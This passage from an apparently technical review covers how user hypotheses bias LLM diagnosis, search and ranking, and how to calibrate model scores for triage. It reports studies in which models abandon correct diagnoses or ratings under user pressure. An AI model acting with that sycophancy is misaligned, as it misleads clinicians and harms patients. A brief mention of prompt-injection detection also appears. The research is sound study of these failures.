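A differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, comes closest to a ranking of retrieved items because it has an order. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model worked through a case alone, after reading an expert's list of diagnoses, and after reading a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis. In every condition, the prompt told the model to do its own analysis.

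The misleading list made 13 of the 21 configurations significantly less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. The share of runs that included that diagnosis anywhere in the list also fell, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. The expert's list raised the average by 20.4 points, but it contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying it. These models wrote their own lists, so they could leave a diagnosis out entirely, which cannot happen when software checks that a reranker returns every item.

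Lopez and colleagues then challenged the models' diagnoses, arguing for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible but incorrect one when it was right.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
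| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with the doctor whether the doctor was right or wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was more selective but rejected about three quarters of the correct arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clearest sign of weighing the doctor's input wrongly. It abandoned a correct diagnosis in 43% of cases when the doctor gave reasons and in 74% when the doctor gave none, even though an assertion without reasons contains less evidence and should have influenced the model less.

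Giving a model more evidence does not reliably stop it from deferring to the user's opinion. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 770 climate claims. The models rated scientists' confidence in each claim on a four-level scale, and the user pushed for a rating at the far end of the scale from the correct one. The table gives the models' accuracy when the user said that several researchers shared this view.

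| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps added | With the experts' confidence statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |

For Gemma and Llama, accuracy fell as the evidence and its gaps were spelled out, perhaps because a stated gap seemed to support the user's doubt. Accuracy is poor even in the last column, even though the experts' statement normally contains the answer. Every pressure prompt ended with "Please rate it accordingly", which a model could read as an order, so the experiment cannot separate sycophancy from obedience. Without pressure, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the claim alone was 53%, no better than answering "high" every time, but its fall to 4% under pressure still shows that the user's statement decided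 most answers.

In software security, the hypothesis may come from an earlier check. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues labelled code with earlier verdicts, such as "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and other cues. These swayed all eight models tested, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code, not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. If that carries over to ranking, a general remark such as "these are probably all false alarms" may shift the scores more than the order, as the changes of tone did in Zhang and Li's test. A remark about a single item would also change that item's rank.

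### Bias in the search, bias in the order

A user's hypothesis can also distort the list before ranking begins. In *query bias*, the hypothesis shapes the search so that opposing items never reach the list. In *ordering bias*, opposing items reach the list but the model ranks them too low. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly distinguishes how a model selects evidence from how it interprets evidence it already has.

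In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) examined how a user's wrong guess affected each of these stages. Their models searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as who wrote a book. Three first-hand records supported the correct author, and three later records supported a wrong one. In one condition, the user said they believed it was the wrong author but were unsure, and asked the model to check. The table compares each stage without and with that guess, and "counter-evidence" means a document that supports the correct author.

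| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened it when returned | Wrong author named after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 99% → 100% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 100% → 96% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 77% → 39% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 99% → 90% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 100% → 98% | 1% → 25% |
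| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 100% → 99% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models failed at the search stage. Luna put the suggested author's name into 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. Searching for the name is a sensible check, but Luna often searched for nothing else. Once Luna had counter-evidence, it did no worse than without the guess. Qwen3-Next mainly failed when choosing which documents to open, the stage most like ranking with a cut-off. The other three affected models opened the right documents but still gave more wrong answers.

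The guess did no detectable harm to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5 either. Sonnet 5 adopted most of the users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so its resistance here may come from having documents to check or from the user's admission of doubt. The newest OpenAI models in either study belong to the GPT-5.6 family.

A biased search can also make the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. The documents were either distinct sources or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases changed every model's answers more often than distinct sources did (76% against 64% for a Gemini 2.5 model, and 70% against 63% for Llama-3.1-70B). Repetition had less influence when the model had already seen a document from each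 side. No user stated a belief in this experiment, but it suggests that repetition could sway a model if a one-sided query returned ten pages making the same claim.

Asking the model which documents swayed it is unreliable. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, it was right for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among roughly nine documents per question.

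### A three-condition test

A counterfactual test for ordering bias can fix the list and rank it under three conditions: with no hypothesis, with a hypothesis H, and with its opposite. Before anyone sees a ranking, people label each item as supporting H, opposing it or neutral. Let $S$ be the supporting items, $O$ the opposing ones, $r_0(i)$ the rank of item $i$ without a hypothesis, and $r_H(i)$ its rank with H. The measure is the mean rise of supporting items minus the mean rise of opposing ones:

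$$\Delta_H = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big(r_0(i) - r_H(i)\big) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O}\big(r_0(j) - r_H(j)\big)$$

Suppose the hypothesis H is that someone has broken into a computer. Of six records, two support H (S1 and S2), two oppose it (O1 and O2), and two are neutral (N1 and N2).

| The user's statement | Ranking | Mean rise, supporting | Mean rise, opposing | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
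| None | O1, S1, N1, O2, S2, N2 | | | |
| "I think someone broke in" | S1, O1, S2, N1, O2, N2 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| "I think nobody broke in" | O1, O2, S1, N1, N2, S2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Half the difference between the two values is 2.25 places, which is the movement that follows the user's side. Half their sum is 0.25 places, which is the movement that occurs in the same direction whatever the user believes. Just mentioning a break-in could cause this second movement by making records about break-ins seem more relevant.

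A test for sycophancy also needs to present the opposite hypothesis, because a model can agree with one side for other reasons. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) had users take each side of various topics. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with users on either side at least 95% of the time. On remote work, it agreed with all users on one side but only 10% on the other. If the remote work test had included only the side the model always agreed with, the model would have looked about as sycophantic on that topic as on cats and dogs.

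The measure shows how much the user influences the ranking, but the tester still has to work out how much influence is justified. The tester can tell the model that a coin toss chose the hypothesis, so no shift is justified. Alternatively, the tester can say that the user is right 70% of the time, ask for probabilities on pairs, and compare the factor by which the odds change with 7/3. The tester should also record which items cross the cut-off. In the example, if staff open four records, the first statement makes them miss O2, one of the two signs that nobody broke in.

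To measure query bias, the tester lets the model search with and without the hypothesis, counts the opposing items in each list, and then has it rank both lists under all three conditions. Differences between the lists come from the search, so the tester measures bias in the ranking step by comparing rankings of the same list.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Xiao and Yu told models that had received the wrong guess either to search for evidence against their leading answer or to read at least one source for each candidate they had seen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

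| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Searching for opposing evidence worked better for every model, probably because a model can only read both sides if its search has found both. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under this instruction and still became less accurate. Xiao and Yu tried the instructions only with wrong guesses, so their effect when the user is right is unknown. They may well do harm in that case, because Shapira and colleagues found that prompts against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four leading models).

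Lopez and colleagues had more success when they told the model how uncertain the doctor was. Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted low confidence, or telling the model that the doctor was inexperienced, restored most or all of the correct diagnoses that the misleading list had removed, and kept the benefit of the expert's list. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, these additions did little to return the correct diagnosis to first place, which matters in triage because an item that returns to the list below the cut-off is still missed.

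Repeated runs help filter out suggestions that a model copies only occasionally. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of the doctor's potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73% of the helpful suggestions remained. The 32.1% counts any suggestion that appeared at least once in 20 runs, so the gain over a single run is smaller. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions in most runs, so the filter did not remove them.

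Training can make a model respond more similarly to users' and other people's beliefs without making it cautious about either. After Atwell and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own most consistent probability estimates, the extra effect of a belief being the user's rather than a third person's fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.13. But a third person's belief, which had hardly any effect before training, now nearly doubled the odds.

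*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) separates the user's guesses from their observations and lets a guess affect the final diagnosis only if an observation supports it. In a test on ten repair problems using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a wrong guess lowered the average score from 80 to 76 out of 100, and the system twice chose the cause the user had suggested. No system without this separation was given the same guesses, so the test cannot show how much the separation helped.

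A stricter version would hide the guess from the ranking model. Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend that, when a model agrees too readily, the doctor should get its list before offering an opinion. *Trusting the Tool* reports a comparable result from code review, where removing unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. After the ranking, software could weight the user's opinion by their track record, multiplying the odds by 7/3 for a user who is right 70% of the time. This would preserve real expertise, but it requires a measured track record and scores that behave like probabilities. Hiding the guess also fails if it is already in the search query, as when an analyst asks for "evidence that this alert is harmless".

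## Scores and stated confidence: when the numbers can be trusted

Weighting a user's opinion by their track record works only if the model's own score behaves like a probability. The same applies to any rule that uses the number itself and not just the order, such as "close every alert below 0.1". *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the items that a calibrated model scores 0.9, nine in ten are positive:

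$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

*Discrimination* is the ability to score positive items above negative ones, regardless of the actual score values. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

A model can rank items well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two of ten alerts are real attacks, and a model scores the attacks 0.6 and the harmless alerts 0.5. The order is perfect, but the probabilities are wrong, since all the alerts scored 0.6 are attacks and none of those scored 0.5 are. The scores add up to 5.2 expected attacks, when there are only two. A model that scored all ten alerts 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, because two in ten are attacks, but its scores would not help anyone decide which alert to open first.

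### Measuring and correcting the scale

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups $N$ predictions into bins of similar scores and averages the gap between score and reality:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that are positive. For the model with the perfect order, two alerts have a gap of 0.4 and eight have a gap of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48.

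The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The same model scores (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.232. The model that gives every alert 0.2 gets a better score, 0.16, although its order is useless. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them is poor.

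*Platt scaling* corrects the numbers without changing the order. It turns a score into log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Developers choose $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of items with known outcomes. With $a = 15$ and $b = -3$, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.956 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.047.

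| Scores for the two attacks and eight harmless alerts | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 for all | 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 after Platt scaling | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Platt scaling works so well here because the order was already perfect. It can't help the model that gave every alert 0.2. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, fixes $b$ at 0. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026), it cut the ECE on a set of product-search decisions from 0.183 to 0.013, so the model's scores closely matched its error rate, but accuracy stayed at 57.1%.

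### Models that return probabilities

A decision model such as Jev answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy et al., 2026) describes its three question types. *Choice* picks one of up to 255 options, *Score* places the text on a scale of two to ten described levels, and *Noul* gives the probability of "yes". For *Choice* and *Score*, Jev also returns a "confidence" value, which is easy to mistake for a probability. With four options and a top probability of 0.7, the confidence is 0.6, because the formula sets pure guessing to 0.

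Jev's developer, TypeSafe, says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities but has not published the method. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, point out that this calibration would hold for the training data and may not carry over to other texts. They tested Jev's calibration by rerunning seven published political-science studies. Jev was better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks where they compared the two. When GPT-6 Luna judged which of two parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The share was 16% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, whose calibration was about as good as Jev's.

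The usual explanation for extreme probabilities is the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4, whose ECE on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after this training. Many of the strongest models can't be tested this way, because OpenAI returns no probabilities when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering, and Anthropic returns none for any model. Users of these models have to rely on the confidence a model states, or on repeated runs.

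The type of question also affects calibration. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev on questions whose correct probabilities were known. The average overlap between Jev's probabilities and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, was 0.918 for yes-or-no questions and 0.886 for Score questions. Overlap was lower for Choice questions, because Jev tended to give very high probabilities to options whose true probability was 0.5 or more. Probabilities can also have the same biases as rankings. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that probabilities read from answer labels depend on the labels' wording and the order of the options.

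### Jev's scores against human judgments

Zhuang and colleagues checked Jev's probabilities against human judgments of web-search passages from TREC Deep Learning. Assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3, and grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant. The team gave Jev the assessors' definitions of the grades and added its probabilities for grades 2 and 3 to get the probability that a passage was relevant.

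The main test covered 2,786 query-passage pairs from the 2021 edition. Of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The figure was 64% for FLAN-UL2, the open model from 2023, and 42% for MiniLM, an older reranker.

Jev was also the only one of the seven models to return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It did so for 1,006 pairs and was wrong on 158 of them. Rounding would explain only about ten of these errors. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that Jev rounds to two decimals, so an exact 0 may be a small positive number, but rounding two grades can shift their sum by at most 0.01.

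Such errors sharply increase log loss, another common measure. Log loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A wrong answer given with complete certainty would make it infinite, so Zhuang and colleagues set a floor of one in a million for $q$. Each such answer adds 13.8 to the total before averaging. The 158 errors alone contribute about 0.78 to Jev's log loss of 1.315. The two open decision models gave less extreme scores and had log losses of about 0.6.

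Zhuang and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 edition and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which come from a newer collection of web pages.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (27 billion parameters) | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.878 |
| Jev | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.836 |
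| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.280 | 0.177 | 0.811 |
| MiniLM | 0.476 | 0.188 | 0.766 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.823 |

Rescaling the scores with two parameters fitted on 43 queries removed much of the expected calibration error (ECE). Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100, though its high scores were still somewhat too high. After scaling, all the models except monoT5-3B had similar ECEs, so most of the remaining differences between them come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant passages. Jev's advantage is therefore that it does this well, which is not what its developer advertises.

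### A hundred alerts, and the ones nobody opens

Suppose a model scores 100 security alerts above 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, the team should expect fewer than 10 false alarms. If only 66% of the alerts are real, as with Jev's web passages, there will be 34. At 15 minutes per alert, the false alarms would take eight and a half hours instead of less than two and a half. If software automatically disconnected the computer behind each alert, it would disconnect 34 machines because of false alarms. The 66% comes from web search, so the share for security alerts could be higher or lower.

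The team would notice errors in high scores because someone opens those alerts, but nobody opens the ones with low scores. Suppose software automatically closes 2,000 alerts that the model scored 0.01. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, about 20 of those alerts are real attacks. If the true frequency is 3%, the software has closed about 60 real attacks, and the team can't tell from the scores. The same can happen in a clinic when a model assigns urgency levels and patients at the lowest level wait a long time.

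Deußer and colleagues found an error of this kind when Jev had to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system. Jev ranked the 116 test messages nearly perfectly, with an AUC of 0.982, and every message it scored above 0.5 was an injection. But half of the injections scored below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have missed them. A lower cut-off would have caught most of them with few false alarms. Qwen3.8-27B failed more completely at finding invalid clauses in German consumer contracts. About one clause in twenty was invalid, and the model never scored one above 0.5.

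Jev's scores were too high for web passages and too low for injections, so developers cannot fix them by subtracting a safety margin from every score. They can instead choose the cut-off using examples with known answers. When Deußer and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples from a set of unfair contract terms, Jev's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75.

Rare events pose a further problem for Jev because it rounds its probabilities. If 10,000 alerts each have a 0.4% chance of being an attack, about 40 are attacks, but Jev would show all of them as 0. Platt scaling can't undo this, since it turns equal scores into equal probabilities. Platt scaling also needs known outcomes, and a team that investigates only high-scoring alerts has almost none for low-scoring ones.

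### One sentence in the prompt

The wording of the question can change a model's calibration while hardly changing its ranking. Zhuang and colleagues also asked Jev a simpler question with only two levels of relevance. Jev's Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322, but refitting the Platt scaling made the scores for the two questions almost equal (0.147 and 0.156). Six other wordings gave Brier scores between 0.196 and 0.308 before scaling, and none was more than 0.006 worse than the assessors' question after scaling. Each wording had its own values of $a$ and $b$, so a developer who edits the prompt has to fit the scaling again.

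Dinzinger and colleagues found an even larger effect. When they asked Jev whether a passage answered the query, its ECE was 0.075, the best in their study. When they asked whether the passage was relevant, and defined relevant passages to include any with "information that directly addresses" the query, the ECE tripled to 0.224. The ranking was slightly better with the second question (nDCG@10 of 0.605 against 0.591). Calibration probably worsened because the human assessors had counted a passage as relevant only if it answered the query, while Jev's scores were based on the second question's looser definition.

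The two studies reported very different ECEs for Jev, 0.211 and 0.075, on similar data. The question was not the only difference between them. Dinzinger and colleagues used five years of queries and put all 100 passages into one prompt; with one passage per prompt, their ECE was 0.125. Calibration therefore depends on the prompt and the data as well as the model, and a vendor's figure is little guide to the calibration of a triage system with its own definition of "urgent".

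Models can give usable probabilities without decision training. Dinzinger and colleagues added up each model's probabilities to estimate how many of a query's judged passages were relevant. A hospital could use the same sum to estimate how many urgent patients are waiting. The ordinary Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model, off by 5.8 passages on average. Jev was off by 6.3, and guessing the median every time was off by 8.6. With the looser question, Jev's error rose to 11.3.

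### New domains and new base rates

A correction can make the scores worse when the data change. Zhuang and colleagues applied the scaling from the 2019 web-search queries to four other collections, on COVID-19 research, encyclopedia entries and news. Jev's average Brier score rose from 0.197 to 0.214, and its ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. The scores improved for one news collection, barely changed for the other, and got worse for COVID-19 and the encyclopedia. FLAN-UL2 also got worse on average (0.177 to 0.199), while monoT5-3B improved (0.204 to 0.175). Jev's log loss improved, falling from 1.044 to 0.654, because the scaling still made its most extreme answers less extreme.

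Part of the problem may be that these collections use a looser standard, which counts even grade 1 as relevant. The scaling was fitted to lower Jev's scores to match a strict standard, so it may have lowered them too far here.

Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling for several rerankers on MS MARCO queries, which have about one labelled relevant passage each, and applied it to TREC queries, which have many more. The scaled probabilities were far too low. When the software kept only passages scored at least 0.5, the F1 of the reranker Prism-9B dropped from 0.507 to 0.057.

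If only the share of positive items changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, there is a simple correction:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose developers calibrated a model on a test set in which half the alerts were attacks, then used it where one alert in 100 is an attack. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Adjusting for the new base rate multiplies those odds by 1/99, which gives odds of about 0.09 and a probability of about 8%. A team that still read the score as a 90% probability would expect nine of every ten such alerts to be attacks, when about one would be.

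The formula assumes that attacks look the same in both places, and that harmless alerts do too. It fails if a new kind of attack appears or a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients, and correcting the scores then requires new labelled cases. The US FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a free software package, Calzone, that measures the calibration of medical AI and can adjust for a changed base rate.

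### Choosing the cut-off from the probabilities

With calibrated probabilities, software can choose a different cut-off for every list. Zhuang and colleagues keep the first $k$ documents, with $k$ chosen to give the highest expected F1:

$$\text{expected F1}(k) = \frac{2E_k}{k + E_n}$$

Here $E_k$ is the sum of the first $k$ probabilities, which is the expected number of relevant documents among them, and $E_n$ is the same sum for all $n$ documents. Suppose five documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Keeping one gives 1.8/3 = 0.60, keeping two gives 3/4 = 0.75, and keeping three gives 3.6/5 = 0.72, so the software keeps two. If an overconfident model gave the same documents 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the software would keep all five.

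For Jev with Platt scaling, the rule had an F1 of 0.638, close to the 0.630 from the threshold chosen on the 2019 queries and far above the 0.506 from keeping a fixed ten documents. Without scaling, F1 was still 0.618, but the rule kept an average of 28.6 documents per query instead of 26.1. Most of the gain over a fixed ten therefore comes from adapting the cut-off to the query, and calibration adds a little more.

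F1 is the wrong target for most triage because it doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to read a harmless message. Calibrated probabilities let staff account for this difference when they decide which items to open. If a miss is 200 times as bad as opening an item, staff should open every item whose probability of being urgent is above 1/200, or 0.005. Scores with two decimals are too coarse to apply this threshold.

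Good calibration does not make up for a poor ranking. Dinzinger and colleagues compared two models built on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping every passage that scored at least 0.5. The decision model Kev-4B was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.132 against 0.218, but the reranker Prism-4B selected the better set of passages, with an F1 of 0.510 against 0.426. Changing the cut-off would have helped Kev-4B little, since 0.5 was already close to its best choice.

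### Asking a reranker how well it did

Many systems return a ranked list without scores. A developer may still want to know which lists to send to a person or a stronger model. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rerankers could predict the quality of their own rankings, using 226 queries from TREC Deep Learning with 100 passages each.

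The simplest method was to have the model write a confidence between 0 and 1 after its ranking. The three Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, wrote more than 0.8 for most queries, but their rankings averaged between 0.50 and 0.56 on a version of nDCG@10 that counts only the relevant passages among the 100. The larger models' stated confidence was not noticeably more accurate.

Agreement between repeated rankings was a better signal. Guo and colleagues had each model rank the list once with no randomness and 20 more times with random sampling, and measured how similar the 20 rankings were to the first. For nDCG, they used a measure that gives more weight to the top:

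$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1-r}{1-r^k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} r^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ items that the two rankings have in common, and $r$ is 0.9. If the first ranking is A B C and the second is B A C, then $A_1 = 0$, $A_2 = 1$ and $A_3 = 1$, and the agreement is 0.63. If the second ranking is A C B instead, the agreement is 0.83.

Averaged over the 20 rankings, this agreement had an ECE of 0.15 to 0.18 as an estimate of nDCG, compared with 0.20 to 0.39 for a method in which a language model judges each passage separately. Agreement still overestimated quality. For Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 0.70, while the true nDCG was 0.56. The rank correlation between agreement and quality was only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 would mean that agreement ordered the queries perfectly by difficulty. Agreement can therefore help users decide which lists to check first, but it isn't reliable enough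 to show that any one list is right.

Agreement between runs is least useful when many items are relevant, because different runs may put different relevant items at the top. Agreement then falls even though every ranking is good. The same could happen in an emergency department on a night with many critical patients. As Guo and colleagues point out, agreement also can't reveal a mistake the model makes in every run, such as one caused by the input order or a user's opinion.

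Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 queries to estimate the quality of its own rankings. The Verb-Num version writes a single number after the ranking. The Verb-List version marks each of the top passages as relevant or not, and software calculates the score from those marks. The rank correlation between estimated and true quality rose to 0.56 for Verb-Num and 0.55 for Verb-List, and each estimate took only a few extra tokens instead of 20 extra rankings.

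Their calibration was less impressive. On held-out queries resembling the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 for Verb-Num and 0.06 for Verb-List. On the TREC queries, it was 0.39 and 0.19. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Human annotators had marked only about one passage per query, so the team used Qwen3-32B to label the rest. It labeled too many passages as relevant, and the reranker learned to overestimate relevance too. All the rerankers in this study date from 2024 and answer without reasoning first, so these figures may not hold for 2026 models.

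Even an accurate confidence score for a whole list doesn't show which positions are doubtful, which is what triage staff most need to know. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRank*, give the example of two lists with an overall confidence of 75%. In one the doubtful items are at the bottom, and in the other they are at the top, where a mistake matters more. They tried using the model's label probabilities as a confidence for each position in lists of recommended groceries. Even when the model put the correct product first, its probability was mostly between 0.05 and 0.15. The correct cases alone don't establish that this is severe underconfidence, as Yan and colleagues call it, because a model that is right one time in ten should give its first choice a probability of 0.1, including when it is right. But the values are so low and so close together that a fixed threshold would be useless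 for these lists.

### Confidence in pairs

A model can also be calibrated about which of two items should come first. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRank*, trained small rerankers that read 100 documents at once and give each a score $s$. The difference between two scores becomes a probability:

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 give a probability of 0.80. A calibrated model is right about four times in five when it gives this probability.

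The team trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on rankings and feedback from two larger teacher models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. All the small models had a lower pairwise ECE than their teachers and got more pairs right, both on TREC Deep Learning and on BRIGHT, whose searches require reasoning. On BRIGHT, the 8-billion-parameter models were about as well calibrated as Jev and better calibrated than two other open rerankers.

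Wu and colleagues stress that they achieved this without training for calibration. But part of their training minimised $\ln(1 + e^{s_j - s_i})$ for pairs in which the teacher ranked $i$ above $j$. This is the log loss of the same pairwise probability that the test measures. The comparison with the teachers is also uneven, because a teacher's figure came from its probabilities of naming each document first out of 100, which were not meant for comparing two documents further down the list.

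Pairwise calibration is enough to decide which of two patients a doctor should see first, or to ask for a second opinion when the probability is close to 0.5. It isn't enough to justify closing an alert, because the pairwise probabilities are the same whether every alert in the list is an attack or none is. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves them all unchanged.

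## Emergency medicine: accuracy, and the effect of a patient's sex or race

An emergency department has to decide which patient a doctor should see next and which patients can safely wait. According to Zhang, 80% to 94% of US hospitals do this with the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI). A nurse assigns each patient's level on arrival. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, define the levels in their prompt roughly like this:

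| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately |
| 2 | High risk, altered mental state, or severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more resources, such as a scan and laboratory tests |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, likely to need none |

*Under-triage* means giving a patient a less urgent level than they need, which can delay treatment. *Over-triage* means giving a patient a more urgent level than they need, which is usually safer for that patient but makes everyone they overtake wait longer.

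### Disputed answers

Researchers need to know the right level to count either error, and the usual standards can give different answers. Most studies use the level that a nurse or doctor assigned at the time. Zhang cites an analysis of more than five million US emergency visits in which staff mistriaged about a third of high-acuity patients (levels 1 and 2). A study that treats staff decisions as correct would count it as an error when a model corrects such a mistake. Wong and Wong (2026) found signs of this in Hong Kong, where patients' later outcomes suggested that the study's language-model system had triaged them better than the nurses first did.

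A panel of experts can cancel out one person's mistakes if the experts broadly agree. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians rated written cases, with five physicians per case, on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. For 217 of 667 cases, their ratings were too far apart to support a single answer. In another review of 20 of the most disputed cases, the reviewing physician agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six.

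Outcomes such as hospital admission or death don't measure pain, and prompt treatment can change them, even though they seem more objective. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may go home because staff treated it at once, and an urgent triage level would then look like over-triage if judged only by the outcome.

### Accuracy since GPT-4

In the best-known early study, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the medical histories of 10,000 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair was more acutely ill. Its answers agreed with the ESI levels in 89% of pairs. On 500 of the pairs, GPT-4 did about as well as a junior doctor (88% against 86%).

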